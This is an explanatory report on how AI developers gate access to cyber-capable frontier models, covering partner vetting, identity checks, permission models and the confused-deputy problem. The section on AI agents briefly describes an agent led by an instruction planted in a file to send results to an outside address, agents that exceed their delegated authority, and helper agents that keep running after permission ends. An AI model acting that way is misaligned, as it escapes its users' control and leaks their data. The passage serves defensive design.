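# Access control for restricted previews of frontier AI models

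## What a gated preview is and what its access system decides

A gated preview is a period in which an AI developer lets only approved organizations or people use a model. An approved organization is called a partner. The best-known previews are of models that are very good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. This skill is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. A hospital's security staff can use it to find and repair weak points in the hospital's systems, and an extortion gang can use it to break in.

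The two main programs date from 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Project Glasswing on April 7, giving roughly 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from everyone else. Each program has an access system, which consists of the staff, contracts and software used to decide who can use the model, what each person may do with it, and when that permission ends.

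### Hosted models and released weights

A trained model is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and retrain it. Developers use training, filters and monitoring as safeguards to stop or limit harmful use. But retraining can undo the safety training, and the filters and monitoring run on the developer's systems, so they are absent when someone runs the model on their own hardware.

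A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The user types into a web page, or connects a program through an application programming interface (API), and gets an answer back. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The holder can use the rooms without owning the building, and the owner can cancel the card. By contrast, a developer who hands over the weight files cannot take them back, and the recipient can pass them on to anyone.

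Releasing only part of the files doesn't help much either. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot built by Microsoft researchers. They worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of it.

Project Glasswing therefore used hosted access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, partners reached Mythos Preview through the company's own API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A user with hosted access can still collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is one reason Shevlane suggests quotas on use. After an account is cancelled, its holder also keeps the answers they already have and still knows about any software flaws they found.

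### Why some users get a model before others

The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the code or from a thief who has copied it. A filter strict enough to stop the thief will also stop the programmer. Such refusals were a practical problem in August 2026, when many defenders were still running into high refusal rates across the leading models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The developer therefore needs an access system that considers who is asking when the text of the request isn't enough.

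Anthropic also restricted access so that the maintainers of widely used software could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Its own tests suggested that the danger had arrived suddenly. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the results of an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment as a benchmark. Willison, an independent developer, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is also a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified here. One reason was that maintainers of the Linux kernel and the tool curl were already reporting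 a wave of good AI-written bug reports.

Anthropic also restricted access because, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to separate harmful from helpful security work, and it knew of no developer that had them. On this account, a gated preview substitutes for safeguards that did not yet exist.

### Four terms, with a bank as the example

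Access control has its own vocabulary, and people who use it loosely tend to misplace the failures.

*Identity proofing* is checking that a person or organization is who they claim to be before giving them an account. When a customer opens a bank account, for example, a clerk checks that their passport is genuine and that the photo matches their face. *Authentication* is checking at sign-in that the person signing in is the account holder, as when the customer later uses a card and PIN at a cash machine.

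A bank customer's contract allows an overdraft of $500. The bank records this as an *entitlement*, a right that holds under stated conditions. For an AI model, an entitlement is the recorded right to use a given model or capability. When the customer, with nothing in the account, asks a cash machine for $300, the bank's computer looks up the overdraft and approves the withdrawal. This is *authorization*, deciding whether an identified user may take a given action.

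Suppose the customer then lends the card and PIN to a cousin. The machine pays the cousin because the PIN is correct and the overdraft is in force. Stricter passport checks would not have prevented this, since the customer's passport was genuine.

### From application to answer

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* gives the fullest public description of how these steps fit together for an AI model. The program took in Project Glasswing's members in October 2026. For example, a power company's security team might find a suspicious program on a control-room computer and want Claude to reverse-engineer it.

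An administrator of the company's account applies once for the whole organization through an online portal. The administrator describes the team's work and attests to certain security measures inside the company. For identity proofing, the administrator should have a government photo ID ready, and a phone in case the portal asks for a live selfie. The company also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic decides whether to admit the company and at which tier. Each tier is a level of permission with its own entry requirements and allowed uses. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for the lowest tier but sets no target for the highest, because it reviews each of those applicants together with the US government.

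If Anthropic approves a company, the company receives a grant, an entitlement that its administrators assign to people or workspaces. A workspace is a separate area of the company's account with its own members, keys and settings. On Anthropic's main business products, the preview stays off until an administrator attaches the grant to a workspace or a staff role, which should include only those who need access. Anthropic therefore controls which companies are admitted, while each company controls which individuals can use the preview.

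The analyst with the suspicious program now needs a credential. A person signs in, while an automated tool may present an API key, a secret string that lets whoever holds it use a model, even someone who was never approved. Short-lived tokens reduce this problem because they expire within minutes or hours, and the system issues new ones to a user or machine it recognizes. Anthropic is moving toward such tokens. In early December 2026 its lowest tier still accepted API keys that expire within seven days, but it will stop accepting API keys on December 15.

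The analyst's request comes from a workspace with an active grant, so that tier's looser safeguards apply and malware analysis is allowed. A colleague in a workspace without the grant could be blocked for sending the same request. Some requests are forbidden at every tier, including help with extortion or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also warns that its filters will still block some permitted work.

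Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers have an exemption known as zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after processing. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on uses it cannot see, including zero data retention and access through other companies' platforms.

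The access system's last decision is whether to withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end a partner's access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A developer can revoke access in seconds, but only after noticing that the wrong person is using it. If a stranger has the partner's own key, every check on the developer's side may still pass.

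### From staged release to the 2026 programs

Since at least 2019, developers had been looking for an option between publishing a model and withholding it. That year OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in several sizes and at first shared only the smaller ones, reasoning that they would write less convincing fake news. This became known as staged release. Shevlane considered it crude, because the smaller models were worse at harmless uses as well as harmful ones, and because OpenAI could not control a model once people had downloaded it.

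When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and gave approved users access through an API. It considered some uses generally safe, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Commercial motives also played a part, as Shevlane notes, and probably have in every such program since.

Shevlane's chapter named the practice structured access, which means building a controlled interaction between user and model that prevents harmful use and also prevents the user from escaping the controls by modifying or copying the model. The developer can put the controls into the software or into the procedure around it. For example, to keep a model from giving medical diagnoses, a developer could remove medical text from its training data, or leave the model unchanged and reject applicants who want it for diagnosis. The programs of 2026 rely heavily on procedural controls.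 Shevlane had already listed the possibility of giving different types of user different levels of access.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began on February 5, 2026 as a pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals went through automated identity checks, and teams that needed more permissive models could join only by invitation. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began two months later with a short list of large institutions instead. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic added more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

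A week later, on April 14, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers and offered customers in the highest one a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. This approach contrasted with Anthropic's, perhaps deliberately. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*).

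Anthropic expanded its preview on June 2 to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Power, water and healthcare were better represented than before. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

By December 2026 the two programs were much more alike than they had been in April. On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its less powerful models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the merged program has three tiers open to applications, and that the original Glasswing members are moving into the most permissive one. The newest version of the restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted users, who now include life scientists as well as security teams. It has the same underlying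 model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers more broadly with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Partners who pass the checks therefore now mainly gain looser restrictions on a known model, rather than access to a secret one.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber became the access system for Daybreak, a larger security program launched in June, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers, Blue for defensive tasks and Red for simulated attacks and similar work. OpenAI released its latest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a select group of Red customers on November 5. It planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Google's comparable Fairwind Program lets vetted defenders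 use the Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on security work.

### More defenders, more ways to leak

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A program with 200 partners leaves out nearly all of them. The benefits to partners seem large. A survey of only some of Glasswing's partners found that they had discovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. But finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone fixes it, and when Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission in October, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Wider access probably helps defenders, but by less than the number of discoveries suggests.

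Every new partner also brings administrators, contractors, laptops and keys, any of which can let an outsider in, as Anthropic learned when unauthorized people used Mythos Preview. Suppose each partner independently has a 0.5% chance per year of letting in an outsider, a figure invented for illustration. With *n* partners, the chance that at least one lets in an outsider in a year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 22% for 50 partners, 63% for 200 and over 99% for 1,000. Real partners are not equally careful, and many share suppliers, so the real risk will not follow this formula, but it still rises with each new partner unless that partner adds no risk.

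A leak of hosted access is less serious than a leak of weights because the developer can cut off the access. The harm an intruder does depends on what the stolen account permits and how long the intrusion goes unnoticed. A developer can reduce both without turning anyone away. OpenAI takes roughly this approach, admitting many people, verifying them, and reserving its most permissive models for those who pass further checks. Anthropic began with few partners and has been moving toward the same arrangement.

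Slow approval also harms defenders. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is about right, a gated preview gives defenders a head start of perhaps a year, and a defender who spends half of it waiting for approval loses half the benefit.

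## The access-control models used to write permissions

After a developer admits a partner, someone has to write down what each of the partner's people may do, in a form a computer can check within milliseconds. Programmers have worked on this problem since strangers began sharing large computers in the 1960s, and the systems behind today's previews still use many ideas from that work.

The example here is a hypothetical partner that makes hospital software, including a program nurses use to order medicines, and holds an access grant for a restricted model. It employs 70 red-team testers, who attack its products to find weaknesses before criminals do. Five administrators manage its accounts, and an outside testing firm sends consultants for some projects.

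### The access matrix

Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes permissions as a table. Each row stands for a domain, which is a user or program with its own set of powers, and each column for something to protect, such as a file. Each cell lists the allowed actions, such as "read" or "write". To decide a request, the computer finds the cell for that domain and file and checks whether it lists the requested action.

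Some entries let a domain change the table itself. A domain with "owner" access to a file can add entries to that file's column, and a domain can pass on any of its own entries that carries a "copy flag". Lampson included the flag because without it nobody could stop an untested program from giving access away. These powers matter as much as the ordinary entries, because an administrator at the hospital company whose cell for the restricted model is empty can still give herself access if she can fill in that cell.

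Most cells in such a table are empty, so real systems don't store it whole. Many keep each column with the resource it covers, as an access control list of the people who may use that resource. Others keep each row with the user, as a set of capabilities.

Access-control lists go wrong mostly because people neglect to update them. According to the *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* (2014) from NIST, the US standards institute, people accumulate privileges over time when nobody removes their old ones. For example, a tester who moves to the marketing department stays on the list until someone deletes their name.

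### Refusing by default and granting little

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Saltzer and Schroeder published four years after Lampson's work, gave the field much of its vocabulary and a set of design principles. One of these, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless there is a reason to allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that when a programmer makes a mistake in a rule for granting access, it usually refuses someone who should get in and who will complain, whereas a mistake in a rule for blocking access lets in someone who has no reason to complain. Anthropic's business products follow this principle by keeping the preview off until an administrator assigns the grant.

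Least privilege means giving each user and program only the access needed for the task. It limits the damage from an accident or a theft and shortens investigations. Suppose 12 of the 70 testers are working on the medicine-ordering program this month and only those 12 can use the model. If someone misuses it, the company has 12 accounts to examine instead of 70. However, an administrator has to update the list of permitted testers whenever one changes project, and a company that finds this tiresome will probably admit all 70.

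Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access. They distrusted shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

### Roles

In role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a job, such as "tester", and then gives people the job. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out the standard version. The system stores one list that pairs users with roles and another, which they call PA, that pairs permissions with roles. When a user signs in, she opens a session *s* and activates some or all of her roles. The system allows her to use a permission *p* if at least one active role carries it:

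allow(*s*, *p*) if some role *r* is active in *s* and (*p*, *r*) is in PA

The split is useful because staff change jobs often, while the permissions that go with a job change slowly. An administrator can add a new tester to the "tester" role without having authority to change what testers may do. The company can also declare two roles mutually exclusive. If nobody may be both an administrator and a tester, the five administrators can grant access to the model but cannot use it themselves. Sandhu and colleagues point out that this protection fails if one person has two accounts.

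The usual complaint about roles is that there are too many, a problem known as role explosion. Large systems already had hundreds or thousands of roles in the 1990s. NIST traces part of the problem to conditions that have little to do with a person's job, such as their location or whether their training is up to date. If the hospital company has six products and three offices, and treats testers with current training differently from the rest, it needs 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 roles for 70 people.

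Roles can also inherit permissions from each other, sometimes with unwelcome results. In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, a project supervisor inherits the test engineers' permissions and can therefore see unfinished work that the engineers want to keep private. The proposed solution is to create a separate private role for the engineers, which increases the number of roles.

### Attributes

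Attribute-based access control replaces most of those roles with facts and rules. Under NIST's definition, the system decides whether to allow a request by evaluating attributes of the person, the thing requested, the operation and sometimes the circumstances. In one of NIST's examples, a hospital rule lets every nurse practitioner in cardiology read heart patients' records. When a new nurse practitioner joins, the hospital records her job and department, and the existing rule covers her.

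The hospital-software company could write a rule that allows a request if the person's job is tester, their training is less than a year old, and their current project is the one the workspace serves. This one rule could replace the 36 roles. It could also cover a consultant unknown to the rule's author, provided the testing firm records the same facts in a compatible way. NIST calls this accommodating the external user and counts it among the main benefits of this approach. NIST's list of possible attributes includes nationality, which is also a factor in some previews.

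Even a correct rule can give the wrong decision if the attributes it relies on are wrong. If the personnel department updates its records at the end of each month, a tester who leaves the team on the 2nd keeps access for about four weeks, because every check during that time uses the outdated record. NIST suggests scoring attributes for how fresh they are, how reliable their source is and how often someone validates them. The system can then consider these scores when deciding whether to grant access.

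Someone also has to translate a policy written in ordinary language into conditions a computer can test, and NIST warns that such policies are often ambiguous. It is easier for a computer to check whether a user is a nurse practitioner than whether they are doing defensive security work. If the system records only that "a tester" used the model, nobody can trace misuse to a particular person.

### Relationships

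A developer can also store permissions as relationships between people, groups and things. Google does this in a system called Zanzibar, which Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, described after three years of use in products including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. Each stored entry names an object, a relation and a user or group. Two entries for the hospital company might be:

`workspace:ordering#member@group:redteam#member`

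`group:redteam#member@17`

The first line makes every member of the red-team group a member of the workspace for the ordering program. The second line puts user 17 in the red team. When user 17 tries to enter the workspace, the system follows the chain from the workspace to the group to the user, and lets them in. Administrators can add general rules, for example that anyone who can edit a document can also view it, or that anyone who can view a folder can view the documents in it.

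Checks that follow chains can still be fast. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar held more than two trillion entries and answered over 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds. A model usually takes far longer than that to write an answer, so speed is a weak reason for a developer to skip the check.

The weakness of this model is that people can inherit access nobody meant to give them. Suppose an administrator adds the outside firm's consultants to the red-team group so that they can see the testing schedule. Every consultant is now also a member of the ordering workspace and can use the restricted model if that workspace has the grant. The workspace's own entry still lists only the red team. Zanzibar's Expand operation follows all the links and returns everyone with access, so an administrator who ran it before attaching the grant would see the consultants.

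A server can also make the wrong decision by checking an out-of-date copy of the permissions. In an example from Pang and colleagues, Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to put new documents in it. If the server checks the old permissions, Bob can read the new documents. Zanzibar prevents this by storing a timestamp with each version of a document and never checking that version against permissions older than the timestamp.

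### Capabilities

The systems above all look up who is making a request, whereas a capability system checks what the requester holds. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. The user or program stores the ticket, and the system allows the request if the ticket is genuine, without needing to identify the holder.

It also has the drawbacks of a cinema ticket. If the holder can copy the ticket and give the copies away, the issuer cannot tell who has access and cannot easily revoke one person's access without revoking everyone's.

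Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argued that these complaints apply only to crude versions, in which a ticket is a string of characters that anyone can copy. In the systems they favor, the operating system keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data, and a program can pass one only to another program that it already has permission to contact. These systems can also revoke access. Alice gives Bob a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to a resource, rather than a capability for the resource itself. When she switches off the forwarder, Bob loses access, and so does anyone he gave the capability to.

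An API key is of the crude type, since a tester can paste it into an email. The hospital company could still apply the idea of the forwarder by keeping the key inside an internal gateway and having testers and consultants sign in there, so that nobody handles the key. When a consultant's project ends, the company can close that consultant's gateway account without affecting anyone else's access.

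### The confused deputy

A gateway of this kind has rights that its users lack, and a user may be able to trick it into using those rights. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. The paper's example comes from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, so the company gave it permission to write files in its home directory. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

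Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having some authority from the user and some from the company, with no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare could have made the compiler check for forbidden file names, but would have had to update it whenever someone created another sensitive file. Tymshare tried letting programs choose between two sources of authority, but some soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

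Hardy preferred capabilities. If the user has to provide a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to provide. Miller and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without having to select it.

The same thing could happen at the hospital company. Suppose it builds a chat assistant for all its staff and connects the assistant to the testers' workspace so that it can answer security questions. When a salesperson asks it a question, the request reaches the developer from an approved workspace with a valid credential, and the salesperson gets an answer under the testers' permissions. To prevent this, the assistant has to pass on the identity of the person asking, and the system has to check that person's rights as well as the assistant's.

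### A rule for the hospital-software company

In practice a gated preview needs several of these models at once. One way to combine them is a single rule for every request, in which ∧ means "and":

allow = G ∧ V ∧ W ∧ U ∧ F

- G: the organization's grant is valid.
- V: the person making the request is verified.
- W: the workspace holds the grant, and the person belongs to it.
- U: the use fits the tier.
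- F: the credential is fresh.

The system refuses the request if any condition is false. It also refuses if it cannot determine whether a condition is true, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Suppose the company's tier allows working exploits against systems the company owns. Three people each ask the model to write an exploit for the same flaw in the medicine-ordering program on a test server. The first is a tester on that project. The second is an administrator, using the workspace where she manages accounts. The third is a consultant from the outside firm, whom a colleague added to the testers' workspace before anyone checked his identity.

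| Condition | Tester | Administrator | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: grant valid | yes | yes | yes |
| V: person verified | yes | yes | no |
| W: workspace holds grant, person belongs | yes | no | yes |
| U: use fits tier | yes | yes | yes |
| F: credential fresh | yes | yes | yes |
| Decision | allow | refuse | refuse |

The consultant may be who he claims to be, and his work may be useful. The company can fix the refusal by verifying him. The administrator's case is harder, because she could attach the grant to her own workspace and try again. The company could require a second administrator to approve any such change, so that no one can give themselves access on their own.

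A computer can look up four of the conditions, but deciding whether the use fits the tier requires judgment. In this example, the system might have to rely on the tester's claim that the test server belongs to the company.

A long rule also refuses some legitimate requests by mistake. If each of the five conditions wrongly comes out false 1% of the time, independently of the others, a legitimate request passes with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If the 70 testers each send 20 legitimate requests a day, the system wrongly refuses about 69 of the 1,400. Real errors would come in clusters, such as a whole team losing access when one record expires, but a partner will still be tempted to loosen any condition that causes many errors.

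The rule can also let the wrong person in when a credential works for anyone who has it. If a tester lends the consultant an API key, all five conditions appear to be true, as with the borrowed bank card. Freshness limits how long this can last. A credential that only works on the tester's own device would be better, because it ties the request to the verified person.

### When an AI agent makes the request

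Many testers will work through an AI agent, a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a task. Instead of typing requests one at a time, they will give the agent a goal, such as finding flaws in the ordering program, and leave it running overnight. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that this makes permissions harder to write because the user states only the goal. The agent chooses the steps as it learns more. Permission for one route to the goal may not cover another, so an agent can finish its task and still have exceeded its authority.

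Agents today often act as their user, so an outside service cannot tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. The hospital company's records would then show whether a tester or the tester's agent had requested an exploit.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that many websites use for sign-in and for letting one application use a person's account on another. The extension would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the actions it attempts. The agent's credential could also describe what the agent is unable to do. In one example, a doctor's text-only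 agent logs in to a medical portal and gives a diagnosis without having seen a video assessment in the patient's record. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a human to look at the video.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that agents should work only under a delegation from a user, and that the delegation should resemble a contract, specifying who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. An agent should therefore never have more rights than its user. If a tester has permissions *P* and delegates *D* to an agent, the agent can use only the permissions in both sets, *P* ∩ *D*. If the agent passes part of the work to a helper with permissions *E*, the helper gets *P* ∩ *D* ∩ *E*.

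Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey enforce this with cryptography, so an agent that passes on a credential can narrow it but not widen it. The protection is only as good as the original choice of *D*. In several designs, a model chooses the permissions that seem to match the task, and if it chooses too many, the cryptography will enforce limits that are too broad.

An agent can also become a confused deputy. It reads files that other people wrote, and one of them might contain an instruction to send the results to an outside address. Zhou and Zhang argue that information may influence an agent's decisions without giving it authority. They would have the system make a separate access decision at each boundary the work crosses. The tester's agent may be allowed to read the ordering program's source code, but it needs further permission to send that code to a model hosted elsewhere,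 share it with another agent, or email the findings to the testing firm. The weakness of such schemes is that a monitor can stop only the actions it observes.

An agent's work may also continue after its permission ends. If the company removes a tester from the project at six in the evening, helpers that the tester's agent started at five may still be running at midnight. The system therefore has to check permission on every request, not just at the start of the job. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a design in which an administrator can cut one link in a chain of delegation. An agent that several people share keeps its access as long as another valid chain leads to it. That is sensible for an agent that works for six testers, but an administrator who wants to stop the agent has to cut all six links.

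## Deciding which organizations are admitted

The hospital-software company's rule for requests first requires a valid grant, and to get one the company has to persuade a developer to admit it. The developer may never have dealt with the company and has to judge it mostly from documents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published criteria cover whether an organization legally exists, needs the model, has authority over the systems it wants to test, has competent staff, and can keep its access secure.

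An applicant can pass four of these checks and still be a bad choice. A skilled and careful testing firm does harm if it attacks a hospital's network without permission. A hospital has the right to test its own network, but it may store its passwords insecurely, such as in a shared spreadsheet.

### What the developer checks

A company shows that it exists by giving Anthropic its registration details and applying from an account on its own email domain. The name on each piece of evidence has to match the applicant's.

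Many security teams fail the test of need because they can already do their work. Anthropic's generally available models will review code and help fix known flaws. A team may need the special program when Claude blocks its work, such as confirming that an exploit works. Applicants to the highest tier must describe what they cannot do in the tier below. Running a power grid isn't enough by itself, since most operators of critical infrastructure do defensive work that the lowest tier covers. OpenAI also asks which tasks an applicant plans to do, and warns that buying its products does not guarantee admission.

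Authority to test a system is harder to document. Anthropic has in-house testers confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI limits its customers to systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Both developers rely largely on the customer's word because they have no list of who owns which server.

Competence matters because a clumsy test can crash a working system. Past work probably also helps establish identity, since a criminal group posing as a testing firm would struggle to produce years of satisfied clients.

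### Glasswing's 100 million people

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's partners mainly by how much damage an attack on them would do. When it expanded the preview in June, it wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it made the estimate or define "affected", which could mean anything from having an email address leaked to losing electricity for a week.

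The figure describes most partners and is not a minimum, but it favors organizations with wide reach, including nonprofits whose free code runs inside thousands of products. BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling administrators' accounts, explained its own admission in *Joining Project Glasswing* by saying that a break-in at a firm like itself could have serious consequences for many others. An organization that serves a single country will usually have a weaker case, since even Germany has only about 84 million people. Singapore, with about six million, was among the countries without direct government access to Mythos in early May, according to ORF Middle East. A minister told its parliament not to assume that the government would always get new models early.

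A partner with wide reach has a lot to protect but may still be careless with the model, so Anthropic required each new partner to meet security requirements before it got access. The June announcement did not list them, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) called them only "strict security control requirements". The nearest public equivalent is the list of requirements for Specialized Access, the tier that Glasswing's members are moving into, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

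An applicant for that tier must attest that it has:

- phishing-resistant authentication, meaning sign-in with a device-held cryptographic key that a fake website cannot capture
- single sign-on, meaning one company login for all its services
- accounts on the company's own domain
- API keys that it replaces at least every seven days
- devices that it manages and protects against malware
- controls on outbound network connections
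- background checks.

The middle tier, Red Team Access, has nearly the same list, but without single sign-on and with a looser rule on devices. For the lowest tier, Defense Access, the company must attest only to using multi-factor authentication and replacing its keys every seven days. Anthropic will tighten both rules on December 15.

An attestation is a company's own statement that it meets a requirement. Anthropic's software can verify some of what a company attests to, such as whether a workspace still allows API keys, but not whether the company ran background checks.

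### Evidence from different applicants

Anthropic publishes a separate list of evidence for each type of applicant to Red Team Access, which allows authorized simulated attacks. Several items refer to CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of a security program; the team's name, leader and approximate headcount; confirmation that someone authorizes each test; and one proof of skill (certified testers, published work or a redacted test report) |
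| Established testing firm | Any one of: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of the incident-response forum FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation |
| Smaller testing firm without those proofs | Business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; at least two certified testers; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
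| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security program |

An in-house team can prove that it has a security program with an outside audit or certificate, the cybersecurity section of its company's annual report, or a bug bounty program that for at least a year has paid outsiders for finding flaws. Operators of critical infrastructure may instead point to a security obligation in their sector, but must also show that they are on the sector's official registry.

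The hospital-software company could submit a recent audit, name the leader of its 70 testers, confirm how it authorizes tests, and add a redacted report. Its outside testing firm would have to apply separately. If that firm opened only this spring, it would fail the one-year rule, but it could still qualify by finding a flaw and being publicly credited under its own name. That exception seems sensible, although one credited flaw is weak evidence of how well the firm protects its passwords.

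Anthropic prefers evidence it can verify independently of the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry or a certificate it can confirm with the issuer. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Even a complete set of documents doesn't guarantee approval.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but reviews are currently taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access, which is for organizations testing the most important systems, has no target review time. A company that qualifies for a lower tier can use it while it waits for a decision. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days.

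### Borrowing from banks

Banks have long made similar decisions under know-your-customer rules, which require a business to verify who its clients are before serving them. AI researchers had taken up the idea by 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of experts, covered such screening for users of powerful models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to screen their customers this way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggested such screening as a way to let virologists use capabilities that would be dangerous in other hands.

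Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contains a more detailed proposal, which divides an access review into a use-case policy and a user policy.

To write the use-case policy, the developer weighs each use's benefits against its potential harms and decides which uses justify access. An applicant then submits a statement of intended use, much as a biologist submits a risky experiment to a university review board. After admission, the developer checks whether the user's requests fit the statement. It can also look for signs like those that make banks suspicious of a business account, such as a change of ownership or a sudden surge in activity that doesn't fit the organization's size.

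The user policy covers who the applicant is and whether they can be trusted. Under US law, a bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. Banks investigate riskier customers further, perhaps by listing all of a company's ultimate owners and searching the news for links to crime. DeepMind proposes that AI developers could check identity documents, lists of known terrorists and the applicant's past queries to a model.

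Companies that make DNA to order already combine the two approaches. US guidance recommends that they compare each order with known pathogens and verify that the customer is a legitimate scientist.

Anthropic also asks both what a team will do and who the team is. It asks about skill and internal security too, which banks mostly ignore because a customer can use an account honestly without being competent at their work. But Anthropic's checklist for applicants doesn't include a company's ultimate owners or its past queries, though Anthropic may look at both.

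The law also sets what banks must check, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI largely write their own criteria and have a commercial interest in the result.

### Are the developers kingmakers?

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the access programs as a new center of power. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios added that selective access lets the developers make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from attackers.

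Critics could point to Glasswing's launch list, which included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. All three sell security products, and they got the model before most of their smaller competitors. ABI Research, a market-research firm, considered it practical to start with the largest companies, because flaws in their products could do the widest damage, but argued that this would entrench those companies' advantages.

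Companies treat admission as good publicity. Escape, a security vendor, announced that it had joined OpenAI's program one day and Anthropic's the next. It is less clear whether admission lets a company build products its rivals cannot match, which Axios named as the question to watch.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects more broadly in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that restricted access concentrates control of AI in a few companies and US agencies, and diverts money and attention from repairing weak systems. It cites an estimate that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months, so restrictions gain little time. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but worries about the precedent. If the estimate is right, a developer also controls who can use any one model's abilities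 only briefly, although it regains that control with each new model.

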